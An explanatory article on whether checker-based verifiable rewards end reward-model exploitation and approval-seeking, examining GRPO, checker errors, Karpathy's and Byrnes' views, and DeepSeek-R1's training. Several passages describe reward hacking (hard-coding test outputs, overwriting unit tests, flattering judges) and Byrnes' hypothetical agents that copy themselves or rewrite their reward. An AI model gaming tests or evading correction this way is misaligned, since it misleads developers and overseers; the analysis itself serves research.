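# Do verifiable rewards eliminate reward-model exploitation and approval-seeking?

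## What is a verifiable reward, and what does it replace?

A verifiable reward is a score that a computer program gives to a language model's answer during training by checking it against a correct answer, a set of software tests or a formal rule fixed in advance. Answers usually score 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, and training then makes answers like the passing ones more likely. Since 2025, much of the training of language models in mathematics, programming and similar subjects has used verifiable rewards.

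The older method, still used for most other subjects, scores answers with a second neural network that imitates people's judgments of which answers are better. Language models learned to exploit that network's mistakes and to flatter the people whose judgments it imitates. A checking program has no preferences, so developers and commentators have argued that it leaves a model nothing to flatter and little to exploit. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe this as a widespread assumption and dispute it in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

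### Training by sampling and scoring

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, so asking the same question eight times may produce eight different answers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy chooses what to do, which here means choosing an answer.

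Earlier stages of training work by imitation. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of web text, then in a smaller collection of questions and good answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers the model produces, so nobody has to write good answers out. The training software samples some answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) so that tokens in high-scoring answers become a little more probable and those in low-scoring answers a little less. It then repeats the process with the adjusted model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the older method, describes this stage as making good tokens more likely, over and over.

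"Good" here means only "high-scoring." Training makes whatever the high-scoring answers share more common, whether that is sound reasoning or length. Lambert lists longer answers, a side effect of this process, among the known problems of the older method.

### Scores from raters

For many requests, nobody can write down a rule for scoring answers. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm one may contain the same advice, and comparing them with a stored text can't show which is better, but people can say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the score on such preferences. Christiano and colleagues applied it to Atari games in 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-step version for language models in 2022.

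The first step is the imitation stage, which gives a model that can follow instructions. In the second, raters look at two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better, and the developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to those comparisons. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual fitting rule, named after Bradley and Terry, ties the numbers to the raters' choices. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

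1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Fitting adjusts the network until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the third step, the policy trains against the reward model, which scores each answer without a rater. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

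Reward models stand in for human raters because training needs more scores than any team of raters could supply. According to the figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run that produced R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or more than five million in total. That run used checking programs, but a run of the same size with a reward model would need just as many scores.

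The reward model stands in for the raters, who themselves stand in for whatever the developers want. Lambert calls its signal "at best a proxy objective". *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of training by reward, describes a variant that adds another layer, with a language model producing the comparisons instead of the raters. Because a proxy tends to go wrong when training optimizes hard for it, RLHF normally subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The larger the penalty, the less freedom the policy has to move away from that point in pursuit of a higher score.

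### Scores from a program

Some questions have answers that a program can check. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 200 is 20,100. The training set stores this question with the reference answer 20100, and the prompt tells the policy to put its final result in a marked place, such as a box. A program finds the box, removes any formatting it has rules for, compares the rest with the reference, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the box does not affect the score. For programming tasks, the program runs the policy's code on test inputs and returns 1 if the outputs are right. For formal mathematics, software such as Lean checks a proof line by line.

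A fixed program of this kind is called a checker. Gupta and Joshi distinguish three ways a checker can decide whether two answers match. It can compare the bare text, compare numbers within a tolerance, or use symbolic comparison to work out whether two expressions are equal. A checker that compares text will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Developers also use language models to judge whether an answer is correct, and these language-model verifiers make the score depend on a learned network again. The word "verifier" covers both these models and checkers.

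Models were trained with verifiable rewards before the method had its name. Wu mentions RLTF, a 2023 method that trained code-writing models on the results of unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from the 2024 report on Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says the name was coined that fall. Ai2's *tulu 3 405B* gives mathematical problem-solving and instruction following as examples of tasks with verifiable outcomes. DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous in 2025.

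The checker replaces the reward model, so developers no longer need comparisons to fit one for those questions. People still write the questions, reference answers and tests, or the software that generates them. Wu describes a tradeoff between reward models and rules. A reward model needs a lot of comparison data and is open to bias and exploitation, but developers can reuse it across many kinds of task. Rules are simpler and usually more stable, but each set works only for the task it was made for.

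RLVR does not replace RLHF in the training of a model as a whole, either. Lambert treats them as separate stages of a longer recipe. Tülu 3 was trained first to imitate about a million examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with a small RLVR stage on roughly 10,000 prompts. The preference stage did the most to shape the model's conversational manner, and the RLVR stage improved skills such as mathematics. R1's training reversed this order and used preference-based reward models near the end. Both of these well-known models "trained with verifiable rewards" therefore also learned from raters' preferences, or from a model's imitation of them.

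### From a verdict to an update

A verdict of 1 or 0 has to become a push on the policy's parameters. The common way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The software samples a group of answers to one question, scores them all, and compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the group-relative advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

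where r is the score of one answer, and the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) belong to the whole group.

Suppose the policy answers the question about the sum eight times, and three of the answers pass. The mean score is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each passing answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each failing answer has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. This calculation follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) in dividing by the group size to compute the standard deviation. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which gives advantages of about +1.21 and −0.72.

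The size of the push depends on how many answers pass:

| Answers that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight verdicts agree, their spread is zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. When only one answer passes, it gets the highest advantage the formula allows for a group of that size. In a group of sixteen, the size R1 used, that would be +3.87.

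*DeepSeekMath* assigns every token of an answer that answer's advantage. The update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and limits this ratio so that a single update doesn't move the policy too far. The paper's scores came from a learned reward model, but the calculation would be the same if they came from a program.

This calculation uses only the checker's verdict, not the reference answer, the tests or the reason an answer passed. If one of the three passing answers reached 20,100 through two mistakes that cancelled out, it still gets +1.29, and so does each of its mistaken steps. If one of the five failing answers had the right number but wrote it as "20,100", with a comma that a crude checker could not handle, it gets −0.77, and the policy becomes less likely to write that correct answer. Had the checker accepted the comma, four answers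 would have passed and this one would have received +1.00.

The rejected answer with the comma is a false negative, meaning a correct answer that the verifier doesn't reward. A false positive is a wrong answer that it does reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that the accepted answer with the cancelling mistakes is a false positive if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wanted the right final number. They add that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. The table shows why this could matter most on hard questions. If seven serious attempts fail and the verifier accepts one wrong answer, that answer receives +2.65.

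Some false positives are worse than others because the policy can learn to exploit them. If the stored reference for the sum is mistakenly 20200, the policy gets a reward for a wrong answer to that question, but it learns no trick that would work on the next one. If a checker passes any answer containing a certain word, and the policy sometimes produces that word, training makes the word more common. Soon the policy can collect rewards on every question without solving any. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it.

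### Rater error, reward-model error and checker error

Reward hacking is the general term for cases where the reward rises while the result the designers wanted stalls or gets worse. It can begin in three places, and people discussing verifiable rewards often don't distinguish them.

Rater error occurs when the people comparing answers prefer the wrong one. For the question about the sum, a rater in a hurry may prefer a confident, well-laid-out derivation that ends in 20,000 to a bare "20,100", which is correct. A reward model that predicted raters perfectly would also score the derivation higher, so predicting raters more accurately doesn't fix the error. Training on such comparisons encourages approval-seeking, which is choosing answers because a judge will like them, whether or not they are right. Sycophancy is approval-seeking directed at the user, such as agreeing with a mistaken opinion.

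Reward-model error occurs when the network misjudges what raters would prefer. The network learned from a limited set of comparisons, and the policy may come to write answers unlike any in that set. For example, if long answers usually won in the comparisons, the network may give a high score to an answer that states its conclusion six times, which any rater would dislike. Reward-model exploitation occurs when a policy raises its reward through such mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a policy that has changed during training. Its remedy was to keep retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers, with a tenth of the data drawn from earlier rounds.

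A checker error occurs when a program accepts a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that, in an audit of mathematics checkers, one chain of checks accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. That checker would accept 20,101 as the sum of the numbers from 1 to 200, which is 20,100. The error came from a hand-written rule for comparing numbers that was too loose, not from a rater's preference or a network's prediction of one.

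Showing the rewarded answer to new raters from the same population is a practical way to tell rater error from reward-model error. If the problem is rater error, the new raters approve of the answer even though it is wrong. If it is reward-model error, they reject the answer despite its high score. Checker error can be found without raters by comparing the answer with the reference by hand, unless the reference is also wrong. The fix for rater error is raters with more time or knowledge, the fix for reward-model error is more comparisons or a tighter penalty on drift, and the fix for checker error is to rewrite the program.

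Replacing the reward model with a checker removes rater error and reward-model error from the scores on the questions it covers, but introduces checker error. Rater error and reward-model error can still affect any part of training that depends on preferences, as the Tülu 3 recipe does for its million preference pairs.

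## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Replacing a reward model with a checker changes where scoring errors come from. The argument for verifiable rewards goes further and makes a prediction about the model that comes out of training. Different authors supply different parts of it. Put together, the parts give four premises:

1. A reward model scores an answer by its likeness to answers that raters liked.
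2. Long optimization against such a model finds bad answers that score well.
3. A checker's verdict depends only on the extracted answer or the test results, so tone, length and agreement with the user earn nothing.
4. A checker does not drift as the policy changes.

People draw three conclusions from these premises: reward-model exploitation ends, approval-seeking ends, and training can run much longer.

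The premise about tone supports less than it seems to. Suppose a user writes that the whole numbers from 1 to 200 surely add up to 20,000 and asks the policy to agree. A warm reply that agrees might please a rater, but the checker finds 20000 in the box and returns 0. A curt reply with 20100 earns 1, and so does a reply that spends three paragraphs praising the user's intelligence before giving 20100. The checker neither rewards nor punishes the praise, so a policy that already flatters can keep flattering as long as its numbers are right.

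Like a checker, a reward model with frozen parameters doesn't change, but its accuracy does once the policy writes answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train it. The premise about drift therefore has to mean that a checker stays accurate whatever the policy writes. That is plausible for a program that compares a boxed number with the reference answer, since most of the response isn't compared. It is harder to defend for a test suite, which runs the policy's whole program and may pass it for reasons the tests' author never considered.

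### Narrow, middle and broad versions

The argument comes in three strengths, and the evidence that would refute one may leave the others alone.

The narrow version of the argument is that when a checker scores the answers, there is no learned model to exploit. This is true almost by definition unless developers add a learned model to the scoring.

The middle version is that the policy cannot game the reward at all. It applies to a particular checker together with its reference answers and tests, and a single exploitable false positive refutes it for that checker.

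The broad version is that the resulting model does not seek approval. Even a flawless checker would not guarantee this, because the model learned to write from human text and may also have been trained on preferences. The middle and broad versions can fail separately. For example, a model that copies the expected test outputs into its code is gaming the reward without seeking anyone's approval.

### Karpathy's "vibe check" and "non-gameable" rewards

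Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, made the case against reward models in an August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024). He imagined using RLHF to train AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Human labelers would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, and a network would learn to imitate this "vibe check". The program would then learn moves that lead to positions the network scores highly.

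Karpathy gave two reasons why this would fail. The first is rater error, because the positions labelers like aren't necessarily the ones that win. The second, which he thought much worse, is reward-model error, because the program would quickly find positions that the network rates highly by accident. In a language model, he wrote, the same process can produce an assistant that answers many prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the policy then finds others, so they have to stop training it after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

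In the same post he called the reward in Go "impossible to game", but he made no such claim for language models. He wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, and he asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke. He also thought RLHF was useful on balance, partly because people find it easier to pick the best of several poems than to write a good one.

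By December 2025, Karpathy had extended the claim to language models. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025), he wrote that RLVR trains models against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions" and that this allows much longer optimization than the earlier training stages did. He credited most of the year's progress in capability to longer reinforcement learning runs on models of similar size.

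This is the middle version, together with the conclusion about longer training, but he claims only in a parenthesis, and without argument, that nobody can game the rewards. The length of the runs only weakly supports that claim. R1-Zero's run went well beyond the few thousand steps that Karpathy gave as the limit for RLHF, although steps in different runs are not the same size. But a long run can be worthwhile even if the policy games some of the rewards, provided it learns enough from the rest.

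Karpathy does not assert the broad version. In the same review, he describes language models as optimized for imitating human text, collecting rewards in math puzzles, and getting upvotes on LM Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. He therefore still counts approval among the pressures on models. He also reports losing trust in benchmarks because their tasks are verifiable almost by construction, so developers can game the benchmarks by building training tasks that closely resemble the tests.

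He had expressed much stronger doubts in August 2025, between the two posts. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he called the reward functions of reinforcement learning "super sus" (very suspect) and thought them a poor way to teach intellectual problem solving. He still rated reinforcement learning above training on examples alone and expected its use to grow. The two statements from 2025 are hard to reconcile. Perhaps his doubts were about reward functions in general and he meant "non-gameable" only for math and code puzzles, compared with raters, but he didn't say so in the review.

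### "Unhackable" rewards in the research literature

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use the word "unhackable" once in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, their paper on a training method called PRIME. In describing their experimental settings, they say they follow recent research that adopts "exact match with ground truth as unhackable rewards", and they cite three papers, including the Tülu 3 and R1 reports. So they attribute the middle version to others and adopt the practice without arguing for the claim. Their mathematics reward fits the description, but their code reward is the share of test cases that a program passes, which isn't an exact match.

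They don't rely on the checker alone, either. A verdict arrives only at the end of an answer, and Cui and colleagues warn that this may encourage answers that reach the right result through wrong steps. (They add that DeepSeek reached similar conclusions about the difficulty of rewarding individual steps, and left such rewards out of its large-scale training.) PRIME's remedy is a second network that scores every token. The score for a token y is

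r(y) = β · log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ),

where p(y) is the probability that this network gives the token, p_ref(y) is the probability under an unchanged copy of the starting model, and β sets the scale. A token therefore scores well if the second network finds it more likely than the starting model did. After each batch of answers, the training software updates the network so that high total scores go to the answers the checker passed.

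The narrow version doesn't apply to PRIME, since part of its reward comes from a learned network that the policy could in principle exploit. Cui and colleagues instead argue that a fixed reward model eventually leads to reward hacking, and that constantly updating it from the checker's verdicts greatly reduces the problem. After 240 training steps, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 36.9% for a model trained on the verdicts alone. The higher score suggests that exploitation didn't ruin the policy, although the whole run lasted only 592 steps, well within the range where Karpathy thought ordinary RLHF still works.

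Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, assert the middle version and then take much of it back. In their section on RLVR, they write that tying the reward to ground truth nearly rules out reward hacking, because a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". In the critical analysis that follows, they add that if a test suite isn't exhaustive, "the policy will aggressively exploit coverage gaps".

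Both statements can be true. A compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, and no amount of charm will get a syntax error past it. But a program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so the reward has to come from tests. In their section on code, Srivastava and Aggarwal spell out the difference. The designers want a program that behaves correctly on every possible input, while the reward measures

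R = tests passed / tests in the suite.

A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored outputs gets R = 1 and is useless on anything else.

Their argument against learned verifiers applies here too. They define a verifier's error as the score it gives minus the score a perfect judge would give. Training pushes the policy towards answers where this error is large, so they conclude that a sufficiently capable policy will eventually break any fixed learned verifier. This reasoning doesn't require the verifier to be a neural network, since a test suite with gaps also gives some wrong programs a higher score than a perfect judge would. The two differ in how often the policy stumbles on such cases and how easily it can repeat them, which is a question for experiments.

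Lambert makes a more cautious claim in *Lecture 5* of the course that accompanies his textbook. He says that mathematics and code give unambiguous rewards and avoid the reward hacking problems of RLHF, and that verifiable rewards "resist" over-optimization. This combines the narrow version of the argument with a softened form of the middle one. As evidence, he notes that developers training on mathematics questions with a single reply usually drop RLHF's penalty on drift, which suggests that they see less exploitation to limit. The penalty is coming back for long tasks in which a model uses tools, though Lambert gives stability as the reason. He also says that the clean division between RLHF and RLVR is a teaching device that is rare in practice, since developers now mix checkers with other rewards, including rubrics. Rubrics are written criteria that a language model applies to an answer.

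The middle version of the argument is safest when it specifies that the verifier is exact. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) opens with the claim that in mathematics and code "the verifier is exact", then shows what happens when a verifier isn't. The researchers turned written rules for making decisions into executable code. They then trained a policy with 4 billion parameters against deliberately damaged verifiers, while the exact one scored every answer in the background. With one damaged verifier, the policy's true reward ended up lower in every repetition than that of a policy trained on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most repetitions. The experiments don't test whether the verifiers that developers use for mathematics and code are exact.

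### Versions from the alignment debate

None of these authors makes the broad version of the argument, although it would matter most for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, want to move training away from human judgment, but their main objection to raters is that they limit what the policy can learn. An expert who judges a proposal before anyone has tried it will mark down good ideas that the expert doesn't appreciate, so the policy cannot learn them. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as a student's exam results or a user's resting heart rate.

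Grounded rewards can include approval. Silver and Sutton allow people to supply rewards if they report their own experience, as when someone who has eaten a cake says whether it was tasty. Their list of possible signals includes likes, sales and profit. They also sketch a reward function that is itself a neural network. It picks signals to suit the user's goal, and developers adjust it according to the user's satisfaction. This design gives up the narrow version of the argument, and because the user's feedback is the top-level goal, the system has a reason to please the user. Silver and Sutton expect people to deal with gaming by correcting bad reward functions through trial and error, and they offer "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

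Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks this plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience but disputes that developers know how to steer them. If the reward for improving a user's fitness counts steps on a wearable tracker, the system can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward for writing code counts passed unit tests, the system may be able to replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Both examples count against the middle version.

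His other objection would hold even if nobody could game the reward. The agents he has in mind choose plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is, and the reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted. If the agent planned to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its own reward function, the correction would come too late. He compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because of the low value they already assign it, even though taking it would be rewarding. On this argument, even a perfectly accurate verifier doesn't determine what the system will aim for in a new situation.

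On approval-seeking, Byrnes predicts the opposite of the broad version. He expects such agents to act kind and obedient as long as it serves them, without caring about people. He says this is not true of today's language models, which take most of their behaviour from human text, so his argument has little direct bearing on a model like R1. But he also claims that reinforcement learning on reasoning, as in R1 and OpenAI's o1, has already produced a small but growing amount of such behaviour. He cites individual examples of this but gives no measurements.

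In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) expects failures of this kind to return in future systems because the reward functions will be "written in code, not in natural language". A program that ignores tone, a supposed strength of checkers, also ignores intentions. A rater who noticed that a model had overwritten the unit tests would mark the answer down, but a test runner that only counts passes would give it full marks.

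Byrnes is less worried about present systems. In the comments on his post, he argued that if a model like OpenAI's o3 can learn that a right answer in mathematics is good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad, since feedback on both is readily available. Another commenter replied that such fixes tend to work in the cases developers test and fail in more extreme ones. The fix also weakens the broad version of the argument. An answer matcher cannot detect that a model lied about how it got its answer, so a person or another model has to judge that, and the model being trained could again learn to please its judge.

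## Why did DeepSeek keep neural reward models out of R1's reasoning training, and where did it keep them?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) stated a preference for checkers over reward models before DeepSeek released R1. It describes V3, a general-purpose model that starts from the same base model as R1. V3's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, writing, role-play and question answering. When a rule could settle whether an answer was right, as with a boxed number or a program for the coding site LeetCode, a checker gave the score. DeepSeek wrote that it used rules "wherever possible" because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This claims only resistance to exploitation, and the report gives no experiment to support it.

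A learned reward model handled everything else. It checked whether the policy's answer matched the reference when a question had a reference answer in free wording, and it scored the answer on its own judgment when there was no reference, as with requests for creative writing. DeepSeek included the reasoning behind each score in this model's training data and said that this reduced the risk of reward hacking on some tasks. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also had V3 vote on answers, including its own. Taking the majority of six votes raised V3's average on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, from 87.0 to 89.6.

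This mixture was adequate for V3 partly because V3 went through little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that all of V3's training after the initial web-text stage took about 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), not counting the work to extend the length of text the model can handle. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning alone took 101,000 GPU-hours.

### The reward for R1-Zero, and two reasons

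R1-Zero's reward, as *DeepSeek-R1* gives it, has two parts of equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format.

The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer or code passes the checker. The policy earns the format reward by putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, which makes the reasoning easy to separate from the answer. DeepSeek calls this system a "rule-based reward model", but it contains no neural network.

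The format reward lets a wrong answer earn something. Suppose it is worth 1 point, the same as a correct answer, and that none of eight answers to a hard question is correct but one uses the markers. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, so training pushes the policy towards using the markers before it can solve the problem. Once every answer uses them, all eight get the same extra point, which cancels when the group's mean is subtracted, so only correctness affects the advantage. A program can check the markers exactly, which leaves the policy little room to exploit this reward.

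For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek ruled out both outcome reward models, which score a finished answer, and process reward models, which score each step toward it. DeepSeek said it did so because it had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training pipeline.

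The second reason depends on the first, because a reward model that stayed accurate would not need repeated retraining. *DeepSeekMath* had used such retraining a year earlier. It is expensive at R1's size, because the reward models DeepSeek built for R1's later training had the same 671-billion-parameter architecture as R1, plus an output for the score. DeepSeek does not say what retraining one would have cost. The case for excluding reward models therefore depends mostly on whether the policy really exploits them at this scale.

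R1-Zero's training also put only a weak limit on how far the policy could drift. DeepSeek set a small penalty on drift and, every 400 steps, replaced the model it measured drift from with the latest policy, so the policy could move a long way over thousands of steps. That suits a run meant to find new ways of reasoning, but it would have left a reward model in the same run with little protection against exploitation. DeepSeek doesn't make this argument. If it is right, the trouble with reward models "at scale" comes partly from the loose penalty and not only from the number of steps.

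Leaving out process reward models also had a drawback. A good one would have given a lower score to the answer that reached 20,100 through two cancelling mistakes, which a checker rewards in full. DeepSeek presents leaving the reasoning unconstrained as an advantage, since it suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the policy could discover.

DeepSeek also chose questions that its checkers could handle. The 26,000 mathematics questions include no proofs, because DeepSeek found it hard to check whether a proof is correct. The 22,000 science questions are all multiple-choice, with four to eight options, so a blind guess earns the accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. The reliability of R1's rewards therefore depends partly on what DeepSeek left out of the training set.

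### Learned judges in the rest of R1's training

DeepSeek trained R1, its model for public use, from a base model in four stages: imitation of a few thousand worked examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, imitation of about 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning with general requests.

The first round of reinforcement learning used the same kind of reward as R1-Zero, plus one for language consistency. R1-Zero had mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, which users would find hard to read, so DeepSeek added the share of words in the intended language to the score. A program could count those words, so this reward didn't need a reward model. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted that small loss in ability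 for reasoning that readers prefer.

DeepSeek first used a learned judge on R1's reasoning data when it built the 800,000 examples for imitation. About 600,000 of them are reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and kept the correct ones. It checked correctness with rules for most question types. For some additional questions, it used V3 as a language-model verifier, asking whether the policy's answer agreed with the reference answer. A mistake by V3 could put a wrong answer into the examples, but the policy had little opportunity to exploit such mistakes, because exploitation needs repeated rounds of reward and DeepSeek applied this filter only once to a batch of answers.

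Language models also helped build the tests for code. The sites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an older model, V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then threw out any test that known correct submissions failed and kept those that caught known incorrect ones. The final tests run as a fixed program, but their coverage depends on the inputs V2.5's programs generated and on which incorrect submissions DeepSeek had collected.

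DeepSeek introduced neural reward models in the second round of reinforcement learning, but only for general requests. Rules still scored the answers to mathematics, coding and logic questions. DeepSeek classified each general request as a helpfulness or safety question, and one of two reward models scored the answer accordingly.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions, rated by V3 rather than by people. V3 wrote its own answer first, then compared the two candidates for helpfulness, relevance and concision. It judged every pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, since a judge may favour whichever it reads first, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. DeepSeek also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the data set so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour longer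 answers. These steps guard against known biases, but they can't correct errors that V3 makes consistently, and V3 had itself learned partly from its own votes.

DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The safety model reads the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness model reads only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible when judging helpfulness. This also means the policy cannot raise its helpfulness score by making its reasoning look better.

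DeepSeek capped the helpfulness model's training texts at 8,192 tokens and used the same settings for the safety model, but it set no explicit length limit when the helpfulness model scored the policy's answers. If the safety model also had no limit, it may have scored chains of reasoning longer than any text it was trained on, which leaves room for error.

### Four hundred steps

The second round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), preference rewards were feasible at this point only because the earlier stages had made the policy's reasoning solid. This explanation concerns the order of the stages rather than how long the policy trains against a reward model, so it is compatible with DeepSeek's.

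The benchmark scores at each stage show how much the last one changed:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After first imitation | After reasoning RL | After second imitation | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (win rate, %) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

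AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to open-ended requests. R1-Zero, which learned from checkers alone, did badly on both. The first round of reinforcement learning on reasoning raised AlpacaEval by 5.7 points and lowered ArenaHard by 3.8, while Codeforces and AIME rose clearly, as one might expect from a reward that ignores style. The last stage raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek doesn't give scores from just before it introduced the preference rewards, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the 400 steps that used them and how much came from the 1,300 steps before.

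The judge on these benchmarks is also a language model, GPT-4-Turbo. DeepSeek had V3 label its preference pairs using the ArenaHard prompt format, so R1 was trained to satisfy one model's judgments and then graded by another model under very similar instructions. Some of the improvement may be skill at satisfying that kind of judge. Human votes offer some reassurance. On 24 January 2025, a week after its release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena's "style control" ranking, which tries to separate the content of answers from their length and formatting. But that ranking covers only the finished model, so it doesn't measure what the preference stage added.

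DeepSeek had no better option for writing than brief training against a reward model. It lists as limitations that reliable rewards are hard to construct for such tasks and that a score assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For R1, it relied on human annotation and imitation for these tasks and ran reinforcement learning on them for only hundreds of steps. It calls scaling up reinforcement learning without a reliable reward an open challenge. V3's general-purpose recipe also lacked a reliable reward for these tasks, and R1's much longer training made the problem more visible.

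### The published evidence for reward hacking

DeepSeek says it excluded reward models from reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking, which the supplement to the R1 paper documents in one paragraph and one graph. The graph, from training with the helpfulness reward model, shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces falls. DeepSeek concludes that the policy was learning answers that the reward model rated highly but people wouldn't prefer.

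The graph is compatible with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The reward model scored answers to general requests, while Codeforces tests programming. Training on one kind of task can damage performance on another, so a policy could lose programming skill while becoming more helpful. The graph would then look the same even if the reward model were perfectly accurate. To show exploitation, DeepSeek would have had to give the high-scoring answers to new judges and find that they disliked them. A second run with the same requests but a different reward would also have helped to separate the two explanations. The supplement describes neither test.

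The graph is also evidence only about a helpfulness reward model, which DeepSeek kept. The models it excluded would have scored mathematics and code, and DeepSeek publishes no run in which the reward from such a model rose while accuracy fell. DeepSeek may well have seen such runs, since *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model on mathematics, but readers of the R1 paper have to take the observation on trust.

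DeepSeek's account of process reward models is no better documented. DeepSeek lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, explaining that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step is correct, because labelling by models was unsatisfactory and labelling by people doesn't scale. It also says that a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking". For this last and strongest claim, DeepSeek cites a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues and gives no data of its own. It adds that the failures don't prove such approaches can't work.

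Cui and colleagues' PRIME gives a reason to doubt "inevitably", since its learned token-by-token reward did not ruin the policy. PRIME used a small policy and a short run, so the result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's experience with a much larger model over thousands of steps. But PRIME also relied on the constant retraining that DeepSeek wanted to avoid, which suggests that the burden of retraining is the better of DeepSeek's two reasons for process rewards.

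DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for picking the best of several finished answers and for guiding a search. A model that only picks among answers doesn't change the policy, so its errors stay occasional.

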